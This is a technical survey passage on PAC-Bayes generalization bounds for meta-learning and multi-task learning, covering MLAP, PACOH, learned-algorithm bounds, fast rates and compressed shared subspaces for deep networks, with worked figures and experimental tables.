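A matrix B with k mutually perpendicular columns of length 1 describes a subspace. The hyperprior gives equal weight to all such matrices. The hyperposterior is a Langevin distribution, an analogue of the Gaussian for this space, with density proportional to exp(tr(MᵀB)). The trace is the sum of the cosines of the angles between matching columns of M and B, so the density is highest when B equals the learned matrix M. KL(𝒬‖𝒫) is the same for every M, because rotating M only rotates the hyperposterior, and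 rotation leaves the hyperprior unchanged. The learner can therefore ignore this term when it searches for M.

Inside the subspace, the prior is a Gaussian around zero with variance σ, and the posterior is a Gaussian with the same variance around the ridge regression solution w_i(B). Their divergence is ‖w_i(B)‖²/(2σ), so the objective becomes

(1/n)·Σ E_𝒬[ L̂_i(w_i(B)) + ‖w_i(B)‖²/(2σ√m) ].

A subspace is promising if it allows a low loss on every observed task with short weight vectors. Nearby subspaces should allow this too, because the objective averages over B.

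### Land mines, schools and collies

Pentina and Lampert tested the algorithms on three public data sets. The feature counts in the table include a constant feature.

| Data set | Tasks | Held-out tasks | Features | What a task predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mines | 29 regions | 9 | 10 | Land mine or clutter, from radar images |
| London schools | 139 schools | 39 | 28 | Students' exam scores |
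| Animals | 49 pairs of classes | 9 | 101 | Collie or one other kind of animal |

The land mine data contained 14,820 points and the school data 15,362 students. The animal tasks were much smaller, each with about 20 images of collies and 20 of another animal. No two tasks shared an image.

Pentina and Lampert set some tasks aside, learned from varying numbers of the others, and measured the results on the held-out tasks. They repeated this 100 times for each data set. For comparison, they ran ridge regression on each new task alone, adaptive ridge regression, and ELLA, a method that learns a shared subspace in which each task uses only a few directions.

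On all three data sets, transfer gave better predictions than learning each new task alone once there were enough observed tasks, and the results improved as the number of observed tasks grew. The shared weight vector did about as well as adaptive ridge regression, or slightly better, when the hyperprior's variance σ was 10. With σ = 1 it needed many more tasks to benefit. The shared subspace did about as well as ELLA on the land mines, regardless of the settings. On the schools it nearly matched ELLA with σ = 10 but improved less with σ = 1. The animal data were too large for the subspace methods.

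The algorithms derived from the bound matched methods that other researchers had designed by hand, without clearly beating them. This supports using the bound to design algorithms, but it doesn't show how tight the bound is, because Pentina and Lampert report no values for it.

### From the bound to working code

For the shared weight vector with σ = 10, the bound would have been vacuous on all three data sets. The hyperprior and hyperposterior have different variances, which adds a constant of

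(d/2)·(ln σ + 1/σ − 1)

to KL(𝒬‖𝒫). For σ = 10 this is about 0.7 per feature, or 7 for the land mines, 20 for the schools and 71 for the animals. Even if v is zero and the learner uses every task that wasn't held out, with δ = 0.05 the environment terms are 2.4, 2.3 and 11.8. With the best λ they would still be 0.52, 0.34 and 0.97, before adding the empirical risk and the terms within tasks, and before doubling the result to cover the deterministic predictor.

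The algorithm can still work well because this constant doesn't depend on v and so doesn't affect the minimisation. The choice of σ can therefore affect the bound and the predictions very differently. Raising σ from 1 to 10 makes the penalty on ‖v‖² ten times smaller, so v can adapt to the tasks sooner, but it also adds the constant to KL(𝒬‖𝒫). For the land mines, the larger σ lowers the KL only if ‖v‖² is above about 16. Pentina and Lampert suggest choosing the hyperprior by model selection in practice, but a valid guarantee would then need a further correction.

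Some of the changes they made to get usable objectives are harmless. For the shared weight vector, they replaced the error rate of the randomized classifier with a convex function that is never lower. The theorem requires a bounded loss, so for regression they started with the squared error cut off at 1, then replaced it with the ordinary squared error, which is also never lower. Both changes can only raise the right side of the bound. The regression objective then has an exact solution, while the classification objective requires a numerical search.

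The experiments with a shared subspace departed further from the theorem. Pentina and Lampert replaced the average over subspaces drawn from 𝒬 with the value at the single matrix M, and the randomized predictors with deterministic ones. But the hyperposterior 𝒬 is hardly concentrated around M. With k = 1 and 28 features, the average cosine between M and a direction drawn from 𝒬 is only about 1/28, so most draws are nearly at right angles to M. The theorem covers a learner that uses these random directions, while the experiments used M itself. A more concentrated hyperposterior would bring the two learners closer together, but it would diverge more from the uniform hyperprior.

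The theorem also requires the learning algorithm to be fixed in advance, but Pentina and Lampert chose C from values between 0.001 and 1,000 by cross-validation. They split each task's data into three parts, learned a prior from the first parts of all tasks together, trained predictors on the second and tested them on the third. As on a new task, the sample that trains a predictor plays no part in learning its prior. A union bound over a short list of values for C would restore the guarantee and loosen the bound only slightly. For the land mines, they reported the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks mines above clutter. This measure suits data in which one class is much rarer than the other, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem bounds an average loss per example.

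## How are these bounds used to train neural networks on many tasks?

For linear regression, Pentina and Lampert could minimise their objective exactly with a formula. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers turn a bound into a training objective and minimise it by gradient descent. The objective adds together the average loss on the observed tasks, a penalty for the divergence of each task's posterior from the shared prior, and a penalty for the divergence of the hyperposterior from the hyperprior. How steeply these penalties rise with divergence matters a great deal.

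### Learning the prior and the posteriors together

*Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (Amit and Meir, 2017) introduced MLAP, a method that uses such bounds to train deep networks on many tasks. The prior gives each weight its own Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Each task's posterior has the same form, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Moving one weight's mean from μ₀ to μ adds (μ−μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) to the KL divergence, so a move of 0.1 adds 0.5 if σ₀ is 0.1, but only 0.005 if σ₀ is 1. Because MLAP learns σ₀ as well as μ₀, it can hold some weights nearly fixed and leave others free to adapt.

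The bound behind the method is

L(𝒬) ≤ L̂(𝒬) + (1/n)·Σ √( (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + E_𝒬[KL(ρ_i‖π)] + ln(2nm_i/δ)) / (2(m_i−1)) ) + √( (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) ).

Pentina and Lampert's proof treats the examples from all tasks together. Amit and Meir instead apply McAllester's bound to each task separately, combine the results with a union bound, and apply McAllester's bound once more to the tasks. Their bound therefore uses each task's own sample size m_i instead of the harmonic mean. But every task's term contains the whole of KL(𝒬‖𝒫), which the joint proof spreads over all n tasks. In the earlier example with 100 tasks of 100 examples each, the total penalty is 0.58, compared with 1.10 for the linear bound with its fixed λ and 0.35 with a grid of λ values.

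The square root matters more for neural networks, whose divergences can reach the thousands. Suppose each task has 60,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000. The linear bound then adds a penalty of 5,000/√60,000, or about 20, while the square-root term √(5,000/120,000) is about 0.2. Guessing at random among ten classes has a log loss of 2.3, so under the linear bound the learner does better by staying at the prior and ignoring the data.

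The hyperposterior is a narrow Gaussian around a vector θ, which lists the means and log-variances of the prior. Each training step then works as follows:

- add a little noise to θ, which amounts to drawing a prior from 𝒬;
- draw network weights from each task's posterior and compute the loss on a small batch of that task's examples;
- add the divergence terms, and move θ and all n posteriors a small step downhill.

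The learner draws each weight as μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so that the loss has a gradient with respect to μ and σ. On a new task, it keeps the prior fixed, starts the posterior at the prior, and minimises the loss plus the square-root term for that task.

Amit and Meir tested MLAP on variations of MNIST. They used two environments, one where each task relabels the ten digits in a different way and one where each task swaps pixels at 200 locations. They trained on five relabelling tasks or ten pixel tasks with 60,000 images each, then measured the error on 20 new tasks with 2,000 training images each. One of the baselines was MAML, a popular method that learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task.

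| Method | Error with permuted labels (%) | Error with permuted pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, random weights | 2.27 | 7.92 |
| Start from one earlier task | 1.07 | 7.95 |
| Same, with hand-picked layers frozen | 0.69 | 6.57 |
| MAML | 1.16 | 3.77 |
| MLAP, McAllester's bound | 0.91 | 3.40 |
| MLAP, Seeger's bound within tasks | 0.75 | 3.54 |
| MLAP, Pentina and Lampert's bound | 82.8 | 74.9 |
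| MLAP, hierarchical Bayesian objective | 0.85 | 3.52 |

The learned priors reflected how the tasks differed. With permuted labels, the prior gave the lower layers a low variance and the output layer a high one, so on a new task the network mainly had to relearn which label goes with which digit. With permuted pixels, the pattern was reversed. With permuted labels, a prior learned from only one or two tasks gave worse results than training from scratch, and the benefit began with the third task.

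### A formula for the best hyperposterior

MLAP must store a posterior for every observed task, and the best posteriors change whenever the prior does. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, found a way to remove the posteriors from the objective. They start from a bound that is linear in the divergences:

L(𝒬) ≤ L̂(𝒬) + (1/λ + 1/(nβ))·KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + (1/(nβ))·Σ E_𝒬[KL(ρ_i‖π)] + C.

The user fixes λ for the task level and β for the example level. C depends on neither 𝒬 nor the posteriors. The bound also covers losses with no upper limit, if very large values are rare enough.

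For a given prior, the posterior that minimises the bound is again a Gibbs distribution, with weights proportional to π(h)·exp(−βL̂_i(h)). For this posterior, the loss and the divergence combine into one number:

L̂_i(ρ_i) + KL(ρ_i‖π)/β = −(1/β)·ln Z_i(π), where Z_i(π) = E_π[exp(−βL̂_i(h))].

The right side depends on the prior and the sample, but not on any posterior. If the loss is the log loss and β = m, then Z_i(π) is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the sample's labels under the prior.

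If β = 10 and one hypothesis in the class has an empirical loss of 0.1 while all others have 0.5, the score −(1/β)·ln Z is 0.17 for a prior with half its weight on the good hypothesis and 0.46 for a prior with only 1% of its weight there. The learner can thus compare priors without training a posterior under each.

With the posteriors gone, the objective is an average under 𝒬 plus a multiple of KL(𝒬‖𝒫), so its minimiser is another Gibbs distribution, this time over priors:

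𝒬*(π) ∝ 𝒫(π)·exp( (λ/(nβ+λ))·Σ ln Z_i(π) ).

Rothfuss and colleagues call this the PAC-optimal hyperposterior, or PACOH. With λ = n and β = m, which they use for Gaussian processes, the factor before the sum is 1/(m+1), compared with 1 in a fully Bayesian treatment. PACOH therefore gives each task about as much influence as a single example has in the Bayesian version, so it moves away from the hyperprior more slowly. These settings suit small samples, but when the loss is between 0 and 1, they also add a constant 0.25 to C, which does not shrink with more data.

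The formula gives 𝒬* only up to a constant, so the algorithm approximates it with a small set of priors. It moves them towards high values of 𝒬* while keeping them apart. For Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that puts a prior directly on functions, ln Z_i has an exact formula. For neural networks, the algorithm draws weights from the prior and averages exp(−βL̂_i). The logarithm of this average underestimates ln Z_i on average, but the bias shrinks with more draws. Each step can use just a few tasks, so memory use stays constant as n grows, while MLAP's grows in proportion to n.

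Rothfuss and colleagues tested both versions on five regression environments and the network version also on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from 50 alphabets. Each Omniglot task was to distinguish five letters of one alphabet, given five examples of each. There were 30 tasks for training and 20 for testing. The table gives the Omniglot error and the root-mean-square error on three of the regression environments: calibration sessions of a Swiss X-ray laser, coma scores of intensive-care patients, and temperature sensors in a building.

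| Method | Laser | Coma scores | Temperature | Omniglot error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, no transfer | 0.529 | 2.664 | 0.109 | 20.5% |
| MAML | 0.730 | 1.895 | 0.045 | 30.7% |
| MLAP | 0.486 | 2.009 | 0.050 | 30.0% |
| PACOH, network | 0.372 | 1.561 | 0.043 | 11.5% |
| Gaussian process, no transfer | 0.876 | 2.240 | 0.276 | – |
| Gaussian process, learned without a hyperprior | 0.974 | 1.654 | 0.058 | – |
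| PACOH, Gaussian process | 0.376 | 1.498 | 0.065 | – |

One of the two PACOH versions had the lowest average error in all five regression environments, although it barely beat MAML on the temperature data. On Omniglot, both MAML and MLAP did worse than a network that learned each task separately.

### Learning the algorithm instead of the prior

MLAP and PACOH transfer knowledge from old tasks to new ones only through a prior. Many successful methods share something else, such as a feature extractor, the settings of an optimiser, or a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert, 2024) covers all of these by learning a distribution over algorithms. An algorithm A is any rule that turns a sample S into a posterior A(S). The candidate algorithms can even include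 both neural networks and decision trees.

The learner fixes a distribution μ over algorithms before seeing the data and chooses another, ν, afterwards. Each algorithm has its own hyperprior 𝒫_A and hyperposterior 𝒬_A. With probability at least 1−δ, for all ν and all hyperposteriors at once,

L(ν) ≤ L̂(ν) + √( (KL(ν‖μ) + ln(4√n/δ)) / (2n) ) + √( (KL(ν‖μ) + E_ν[K(A)] + ln(8mn/δ) + 1) / (2mn) ),

where K(A) = KL(𝒬_A‖𝒫_A) + Σ E[KL(A(S_i)‖π)], with π drawn from 𝒬_A.

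The first square root, which covers the step to new tasks, penalizes only the choice of algorithm. The hyperposterior appears only in the second, where it measures how similar the algorithm's outputs are across tasks. The learner doesn't need it for a new task because it just runs A. Fitting the hyperposterior to the data therefore adds little to the bound. In the example with 100 tasks of 100 examples, raising KL(𝒬_A‖𝒫_A) from 0 to 5 adds about 0.001. In Amit and Meir's bound, the same change adds about 0.05 to the environment term alone.

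The proof follows the two-level pattern, but the object now contains an algorithm as well as a prior and n hypotheses. The square root comes from a union bound over 4mn values of λ. If the algorithms differ only in their prior, we recover the earlier setting, and the total penalty in the example is 0.35.

Zakerinia and colleagues used the extra freedom to separate two uses of the prior in earlier methods. MLAP starts training on a new task at the prior and also penalises moves away from it, but the best starting point need not be the best distribution for the penalty. They let an algorithm consist of two distributions, one for each use. The two are equal during the first half of training. The learner then freezes the starting distribution, restarts the tasks' posteriors from it, and continues to learn the penalty distribution.

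They used MNIST tasks like Amit and Meir's but with far less data. There were 10 training tasks with 600 images each and 20 new tasks with 100 images each. Two of the rival objectives came from Rezazadeh's *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (2022) and a 2022 paper by Guan and Lu on fast rates.

| Method | Error with shuffled pixels (%) | Error with permuted labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
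| Each task alone | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| MLAP | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| Rezazadeh's bound | 11.2 | 90.1 |
| Guan and Lu's kl bound | 20.5 | 89.9 |
| Learned algorithm, same start and anchor | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| Learned algorithm, separate start and anchor | 9.9 | 7.9 |

Separating the two roles halved the error on tasks with permuted labels. On tasks with shuffled pixels, the learner chose almost the same distribution for both roles, so separating them made no difference. Without the separation, the new bound did about as well as MLAP.

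### Does the guarantee do the work?

Low test errors don't show that the guarantee contributed anything, and the theorems don't cover most of these experiments. The theorems require the new tasks' samples to come from the same process as the old ones, but Amit and Meir used 60,000 images for each old task and 2,000 for each new one, and Zakerinia and colleagues used 600 and 100. In 2021, Ding and colleagues adapted the PACOH bounds to allow for such a drop in sample size. Amit and Meir also trained with the log loss, which has no upper limit, and tested the network at the centre of the posterior instead of the randomized one. They note that a guarantee could still hold for a loss cut off at 1.

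Rothfuss and colleagues departed further from the theory in a test on vaccine design. They learned a prior from five variants of an immune-system protein, then used it to search more than 800 peptides for those that bind best to a sixth variant. The search came close to the best choice in fewer than ten trials. The theory assumes that the test task is drawn at random from the same environment as the training tasks, but they deliberately chose the most genetically dissimilar variant for the test.

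The bounds would also have been vacuous for the MNIST networks. Amit and Meir's network for permuted labels has more than 20,000 weights, so its prior has more than 40,000 parameters. The hyperprior has a standard deviation of 2,000 and the hyperposterior has one of 0.001, so each parameter adds 14 to KL(𝒬‖𝒫). The total is at least 560,000, which puts the environment term alone above 260 with five tasks. With the settings of Zakerinia and colleagues and ten tasks, that term exceeds 200. They computed their bound only for a much smaller problem, linear classifiers with two features, where it was non-vacuous with ten or more tasks. The journal version of PACOH, *Scalable PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning via the PAC-Optimal Hyper-Posterior* (2022), likewise evaluates its bounds on linear and logistic regression.

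Amit and Meir's formula adds the constant 14 once rather than once per parameter. Because the constant is under a square root, its size affects the training as well as the bound. Raising one task's divergence from 0 to 5,000 adds 0.19 to that task's penalty under their formula, but only 0.01 if 14 is added for every parameter. Zakerinia and colleagues report that they fixed a bug in how the MLAP code computed KL divergences, which later papers had inherited, and reran all methods with the corrected code.

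Amit and Meir answer the objection by pointing to the failure of the linear bound, which they take as evidence that a tight bound is critical for performance. But gradient descent responds to the slope of a penalty, not its value, and at a divergence of 5,000 the linear bound is about 200 times as steep as the square-root bound. This steepness could also explain the failure. Zakerinia and colleagues give a similar explanation for the 90% errors in their own table, where the complexity terms were so large that training mostly reduced them and hardly fitted the data. A valid bound can therefore be useless as a training objective. The hierarchical Bayesian objective, which has similar terms but no guarantee, did as well as MLAP's bounds, so a good objective need not be a bound.

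The comparison with the Gaussian process that had no hyperprior is better evidence for the theory. That method maximises the same marginal likelihoods as PACOH but has no penalty for moving the prior. On the laser data, its error was 0.974, worse than learning each task alone, while PACOH's was 0.376. On synthetic data with fewer than about 100 tasks, it did much better on observed tasks than on new ones, and this gap disappeared as tasks were added. PACOH showed hardly any gap. So the penalty helps when tasks are few, as the theory predicts, although a Bayesian would have included one too. The bounds served as regularisers in these experiments, and the results support the form of the bounds rather than the guarantee they provide.

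### Newer methods and in-context learning

Some recent work uses PAC-Bayes theory to support a training objective that was not derived from a bound. *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Anjum, Stockman and colleagues, 2025) extends MAML to look for starting weights in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Its objective combines the ordinary loss with the loss after an unfavourable small change. The idea is related to MLAP's, since a Gaussian posterior also has a low loss only if nearby weights do, but MLAP averages over random changes instead of looking for a bad one.

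*Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* examines learners that, like PACOH's, use a Gibbs posterior within each task. For these learners, a variance condition that guarantees fast rates always holds at the level of tasks, even if it fails for the examples within them. *Adaptive Meta-Learning via data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023), by Friedman and Meir, applies data-dependent bounds to image classification with few examples and reports significantly lower generalisation error without extra data for adaptation.

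Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This in-context learning fits the same scheme if each pretraining prompt counts as a task and its examples as that task's sample. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse it this way for regression. They assume each prompt is generated by drawing a type of task, such as linear regression, then a particular function, and then the examples. The best possible predictor is the Bayesian one whose prior matches how often each function occurs.

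Under squared loss, the model's error splits into two parts. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and this ideal predictor. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, the expected Bayes gap after n prompts of m examples is at most of order

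k^(−2α/d) + k/(nm) + 1/n,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here k is the number of features that the model learns, d is the dimension of an example including its label, and α measures how smooth the ideal predictor is. More features improve the approximation but take more data to learn. As in the two-level bounds, one term shrinks with the total number of examples and another only with the number of tasks.

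Wakayama and Suzuki also prove that uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially as the prompt grows. After a few examples, the task is only as hard as it would be if its type were given from the start.

In this analysis, the model minimises the plain average loss over the pretraining prompts, without the hyperprior or KL penalty used in PAC-Bayes training. The proof draws on sequential learning theory. It gives a rate for the expected error with unspecified constants, so a user can't compute a numerical guarantee for a particular model from it. The PAC-Bayes certificates for language models described earlier do give numerical guarantees, but they take the pretrained model as given and cover new problems from the fine-tuning distribution, not new tasks.

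## Are bounds over many tasks tight enough to be informative?

The bounds for the MNIST networks in the previous section were vacuous by a wide margin. Researchers have since computed informative bounds for networks of similar size, but these bounds apply to the average loss on the tasks already observed, not to the loss on a new task. Such a bound can be much tighter because it uses every example, whereas each task provides only one observation of the environment.

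### Seen and unseen tasks

Write T for the total divergence from the two-level proof,

T = KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + Σ E_𝒬[KL(ρ_i‖π)].

If each of the n tasks has m examples, the PAC-Bayes-kl argument works for all nm examples together. With probability at least 1−δ, for all hyperposteriors and posteriors at once,

kl(L̂(𝒬)‖L̃(𝒬)) ≤ (T + ln(2√(nm)/δ)) / (nm).

This bound on the multi-task risk doesn't need a task environment, so the user may pick the tasks by hand as long as the examples are independent. In the earlier example with 100 tasks of 100 examples each, T is 205, and the bound is 0.021 if the training loss is zero.

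The number of observed tasks limits how tight a bound on the average loss on unseen tasks can be. Suppose we know for certain that a learner makes no mistakes on 30 tasks. If it fails completely on 9% of the tasks in the environment, a random draw of 30 tasks still includes none of those with probability 0.91³⁰, or 5.9%. At 95% confidence, no valid bound can therefore guarantee an average loss below about 0.095. With 1,000 tasks, this limit falls to 0.003.

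### Fast rates at both levels

The kl inequality also works for the step to new tasks, with the n tasks as the observations:

kl(L̃(𝒬)‖L(𝒬)) ≤ (KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(4√n/δ)) / n.

The user first finds the largest multi-task risk that the within-task bound allows, using half of δ, and then the largest transfer risk that the second bound allows. Zakerinia and Lampert note that when the losses are small, the penalty shrinks like 1/n + 1/m instead of 1/√n + 1/√m. The following table compares these bounds with the square-root bounds from Pinsker's inequality, again with KL(𝒬‖𝒫) = 5, an average divergence of 2 per task and δ = 0.05.

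| Tasks | Examples per task | Training loss | Square-root bound | kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The gain is large when the learner fits the observed tasks well and almost disappears at a training loss of 20%.

In 2022, Guan and Lu derived fast rates from Catoni's inequality, and so did Rezazadeh. Rezazadeh's *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* lets the user pick one convex function for the environment and another for the examples. Squared differences at both levels lead to the bound behind MLAP, and plain differences lead to the one behind PACOH. The paper's own fast-rate bound has two constants, λ₁ and λ₂, both above 1/2. With a = 1 − 1/(2λ₁) and b = 1 − 1/(2λ₂), it is

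L(𝒬) ≤ L̂(𝒬)/(ab) + (λ₁/a)·(KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2/δ))/n + (λ₂/(ab))·(KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + D + ln(2n/δ))/m,

where D is the average divergence per task.

The penalties shrink like 1/n and 1/m, but the bound also multiplies the training loss. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the bound is at least four times the training loss. Raising both constants to 10 reduces that factor to 1.1 but makes the penalties about three to five times larger. *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* raises a similar objection to Guan and Lu's bound, that tuning the factor to 1 brings back the slow rate.

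A fast rate also doesn't guarantee a small bound. With 100 tasks of 100 examples each and zero training loss, the fast-rate bound is 0.64 even with the best constants. It is worse than the square-root bound because its last term includes all of KL(𝒬‖𝒫) and a union bound over the tasks. Rezazadeh's paper also has a bound with a single square root, which gives 0.58. The paper reports test errors for networks trained with these bounds, but not the values of the bounds.

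### Why learning the prior can be cheap

Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif avoid the multiplied training loss by studying the excess loss over the best hypothesis for each task. Fast rates for this quantity usually require Bernstein's condition, which limits the average squared excess loss to a constant times the average excess loss. A hypothesis that is nearly as good as the best one must then have nearly the same loss as the best one on most examples. The excess loss of a Gibbs posterior shrinks like 1/m under this condition and like 1/√m without it.

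*Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* proves that Bernstein's condition, with tasks in place of examples, always holds for the choice of a prior if the loss is bounded and the learner uses the exact Gibbs posterior within each task. The proof uses the same score as PACOH, −(1/β)·ln Z_i(π), where lower is better. Suppose β = 1 and two priors have Z = 0.1 and Z = 0.9 on some task. Their scores are 2.30 and 0.11, which average 1.20. An even mixture of the two priors has Z = 0.5 and a better score of 0.69. The more two priors differ on individual tasks, the more mixing them helps. But no prior, including a mixture, can improve on the best prior's average score, so any prior with almost the same average score must also have similar scores on most tasks.

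Learning the prior therefore adds an excess loss of order 1/n, even if the excess loss within tasks shrinks only like 1/√m. Suppose there are a million hypotheses, but the best one for every task belongs to an unknown set of ten. Ignoring constants, learning each task alone gives an excess loss of ln(1,000,000)/m, or 13.8/m. Learning the set from other tasks gives 2.3/m for choosing among the ten plus 132/n for finding them, which is lower only when there are more than about 11 times as many tasks as examples per task. The benefit can be even greater with Gaussian priors on d weights. If the best weights vary little enough between tasks, the whole excess loss is of order (d + ln n)/n, with no 1/m term.

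These results describe averages over all possible samples and compare the learner with an ideal one whose loss is unknown, so a user can't use them to certify the loss of a particular trained model. It is also not known whether the result extends to the approximate Gibbs posteriors used with neural networks.

### Tasks of different sizes

Tasks rarely have equal sample sizes in practice, and Zakerinia and Lampert found that the usual kl proof fails when the sizes differ. Suppose two tasks have 10 and 1,000 examples, and each prediction is wrong with a tiny probability p. With probability close to p¹⁰, the learner is wrong on all ten examples of the small task and right on all the others, so the average of the two training losses is 1/2. The proof requires the mean of exp(2λ·kl(L̂‖p)) to be bounded, where λ is the effective number of examples per task in the bound. In this case the exponential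 is about p^(−λ)/4^λ, so it contributes about p^(10−λ)/4^λ to the mean. If λ is above 10, this contribution grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proof therefore works only if every task is counted as having no more examples than the smallest one.

Their solution is to keep the tasks separate inside the bound:

Σ m_i·kl(L̂_i‖L_i) ≤ T + ln(1/δ) + Σ ln(2√m_i),

where L̂_i and L_i are the training and expected loss on task i. A computer then searches for the largest average of the L_i that satisfies this inequality. Extra examples for one task now tighten the guarantee for that task, however small the others are. The drawback is a logarithmic term for every task. With 100 tasks of 100 examples, these terms add up to 300, more than the total divergence of 205. They raise the bound at zero training loss from 0.021 to 0.050. A Catoni-type version avoids the logarithms, but the user has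 to fix its parameters in advance.

Unequal samples also raise the question of what to average. A company that trains one model per customer may want every customer to count equally. If the tasks are products and the examples are sales, it may prefer to weight each task by its sample size so as to make as few mistakes as possible overall. This second average has a simpler bound,

kl(L̂‖L) ≤ (T + ln(2√M/δ)) / M,

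where M is the total number of examples and both losses are weighted by sample size.

Zakerinia and Lampert computed both guarantees for linear classifiers on reviews of 953 products. Each product had between 102 and 22,530 training reviews, with a harmonic mean of 860. They also made an easier version of the dataset by adding a tenth of the label's value to every feature.

| Version | Weighting | Training error | Square-root bound | New kl bound | Old kl bound, smallest sample |
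|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | By task | 21.4% | 38.8% | 38.0% | 71.0% |
| Original | By example | 15.2% | 25.5% | 23.5% | – |
| Easier | By task | 1.1% | 18.7% | 13.6% | 45.5% |
| Easier | By example | 1.7% | 12.2% | 5.9% | – |

All the new bounds are informative, but on the original data they are hardly better than the square-root bound when every product counts equally.

### Other theories of learning across tasks

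Information-theoretic bounds replace the divergence with mutual information, which here measures how much the learned parameters reveal about the training data. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the average gap between the loss on new tasks and the training loss by a term of order √(I/(nm)), where I is the information that the shared and task-specific parameters together contain about all the samples. I usually grows with n and m. The bound holds on average over samples, not with high probability for the observed sample. Computing I also requires knowing how the learner would behave on other samples, so the user can't calculate it directly from the data.

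The nm in the denominator is plausible only if examples from one task are as informative as independent draws from the environment. If each task's labels are all 0 or all 1, a thousand examples from one task are no more informative about the next task than a single example. Liu also considers training on a broad set of tasks for use on a narrow subset. Adding tasks only weakly related to that subset helps little and can loosen the bound.

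Representation-learning theory assumes that one set of features suits all tasks, so that a new task needs only a simple predictor on top of them. Earlier results show that sharing features reduces the number of examples a new task needs. But according to Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, the error rates in those results don't improve with more pretraining data, although they do in practice. Their method looks for features that keep the predictor simple even on the observed task that needs the most complex one. With m examples from each old task and N from the new one, the squared error above the best possible is at most of order

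(N/ln N)^(−β + c/(ln m)^γ),

where β is the ideal rate and c and γ are constants.

More data per old task makes the error on the new task fall faster as N grows, but the improvement is slow. With γ = 1, c = 1 and β = 0.8, going from 1,000 to a million examples per old task raises the exponent from 0.66 to 0.73. The number of old tasks doesn't appear in the formula and only has to exceed a power of ln m, so that the observed tasks represent the whole family. Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to construct a class of features that meets all their assumptions.

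The next table shows how the results depend on n and m, with the divergences held fixed for unseen tasks. In the row on unequal samples, m_h is the harmonic mean of the sample sizes.

| Result | Order with low loss | Order otherwise | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks, kl | T/(nm) | √(T/(nm)) | Independent examples, equal samples |
| Seen tasks, Zakerinia and Lampert | Found numerically | √((T + n ln m_h)/(n·m_h)) | Independent examples, samples of similar order |
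| Unseen task, Pentina and Lampert | 1/√n + 1/√m | 1/√n + 1/√m | Tasks from one environment |
| Unseen task, kl at both levels | 1/n + 1/m | 1/√n + 1/√m | Tasks from one environment |
| Unseen task, *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* | 1/n + 1/m, if Bernstein's condition holds within tasks | 1/n + 1/√m | Exact Gibbs posteriors; excess loss, on average over samples |
| Unseen task, Liu | √(I/(nm)) | √(I/(nm)) | On average over samples |

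### Deep networks that share a subspace

Rates don't account for the size of the divergence, which was large enough to make the bounds for deep networks vacuous. In *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025) reduced the divergence by describing all the networks together in very few bits.

They build on an older finding that a network can learn a single task by starting from random weights θ₀ and moving only within a small random subspace, θ = θ₀ + Pw. Here P is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the short vector w. For one task with shuffled MNIST pixels, a vector of 400 numbers was enough for a network with 21,840 weights to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training.

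With many tasks, the learner can choose the subspace too. It learns k directions that all tasks share, each built from l trainable numbers and a fixed random matrix. Each task then needs only k numbers of its own, which specify how far to move in each direction. For 30 tasks with shuffled pixels, k = 10 and l = 65 were enough. The shared directions take 650 numbers and the tasks take 300, for a total of 950, or about 32 per task instead of 400. In tests with 10 to 100 tasks, the count per task fell as tasks were added.

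To turn these numbers into a bound, Zakerinia and colleagues rounded them to a short list of values and gave frequent values shorter codes. The shared directions took 2,323 bits and the numbers for all 30 tasks took 508. The total is 2,831 bits, or 94 per task, compared with 855 for a network trained alone. As in the bounds for compressed language models, a code of C bits corresponds to a divergence of C·ln 2, so the total divergence is 1,962, spread over 60,000 images. With a training error of 0.101, the kl bound on the average error is 0.196.

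The following table gives the results for all the data sets. Folktables contains US census records, and each region is a task. Each split-CIFAR task contains 3 of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10 or 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

| Data set and network | Tasks × examples | Numbers per task, alone | Numbers per task, together | Bound, alone | Bound, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 30 × 2,000 | 400 | 32 | 0.612 | 0.196 |
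| MNIST, permuted labels | 30 × 2,000 | 300 | 167 | 0.576 | 0.350 |
| Folktables | 60 × 900 | 50 | 10 | 0.566 | 0.388 |
| Product reviews | 60 × 2,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.332 | 0.203 |
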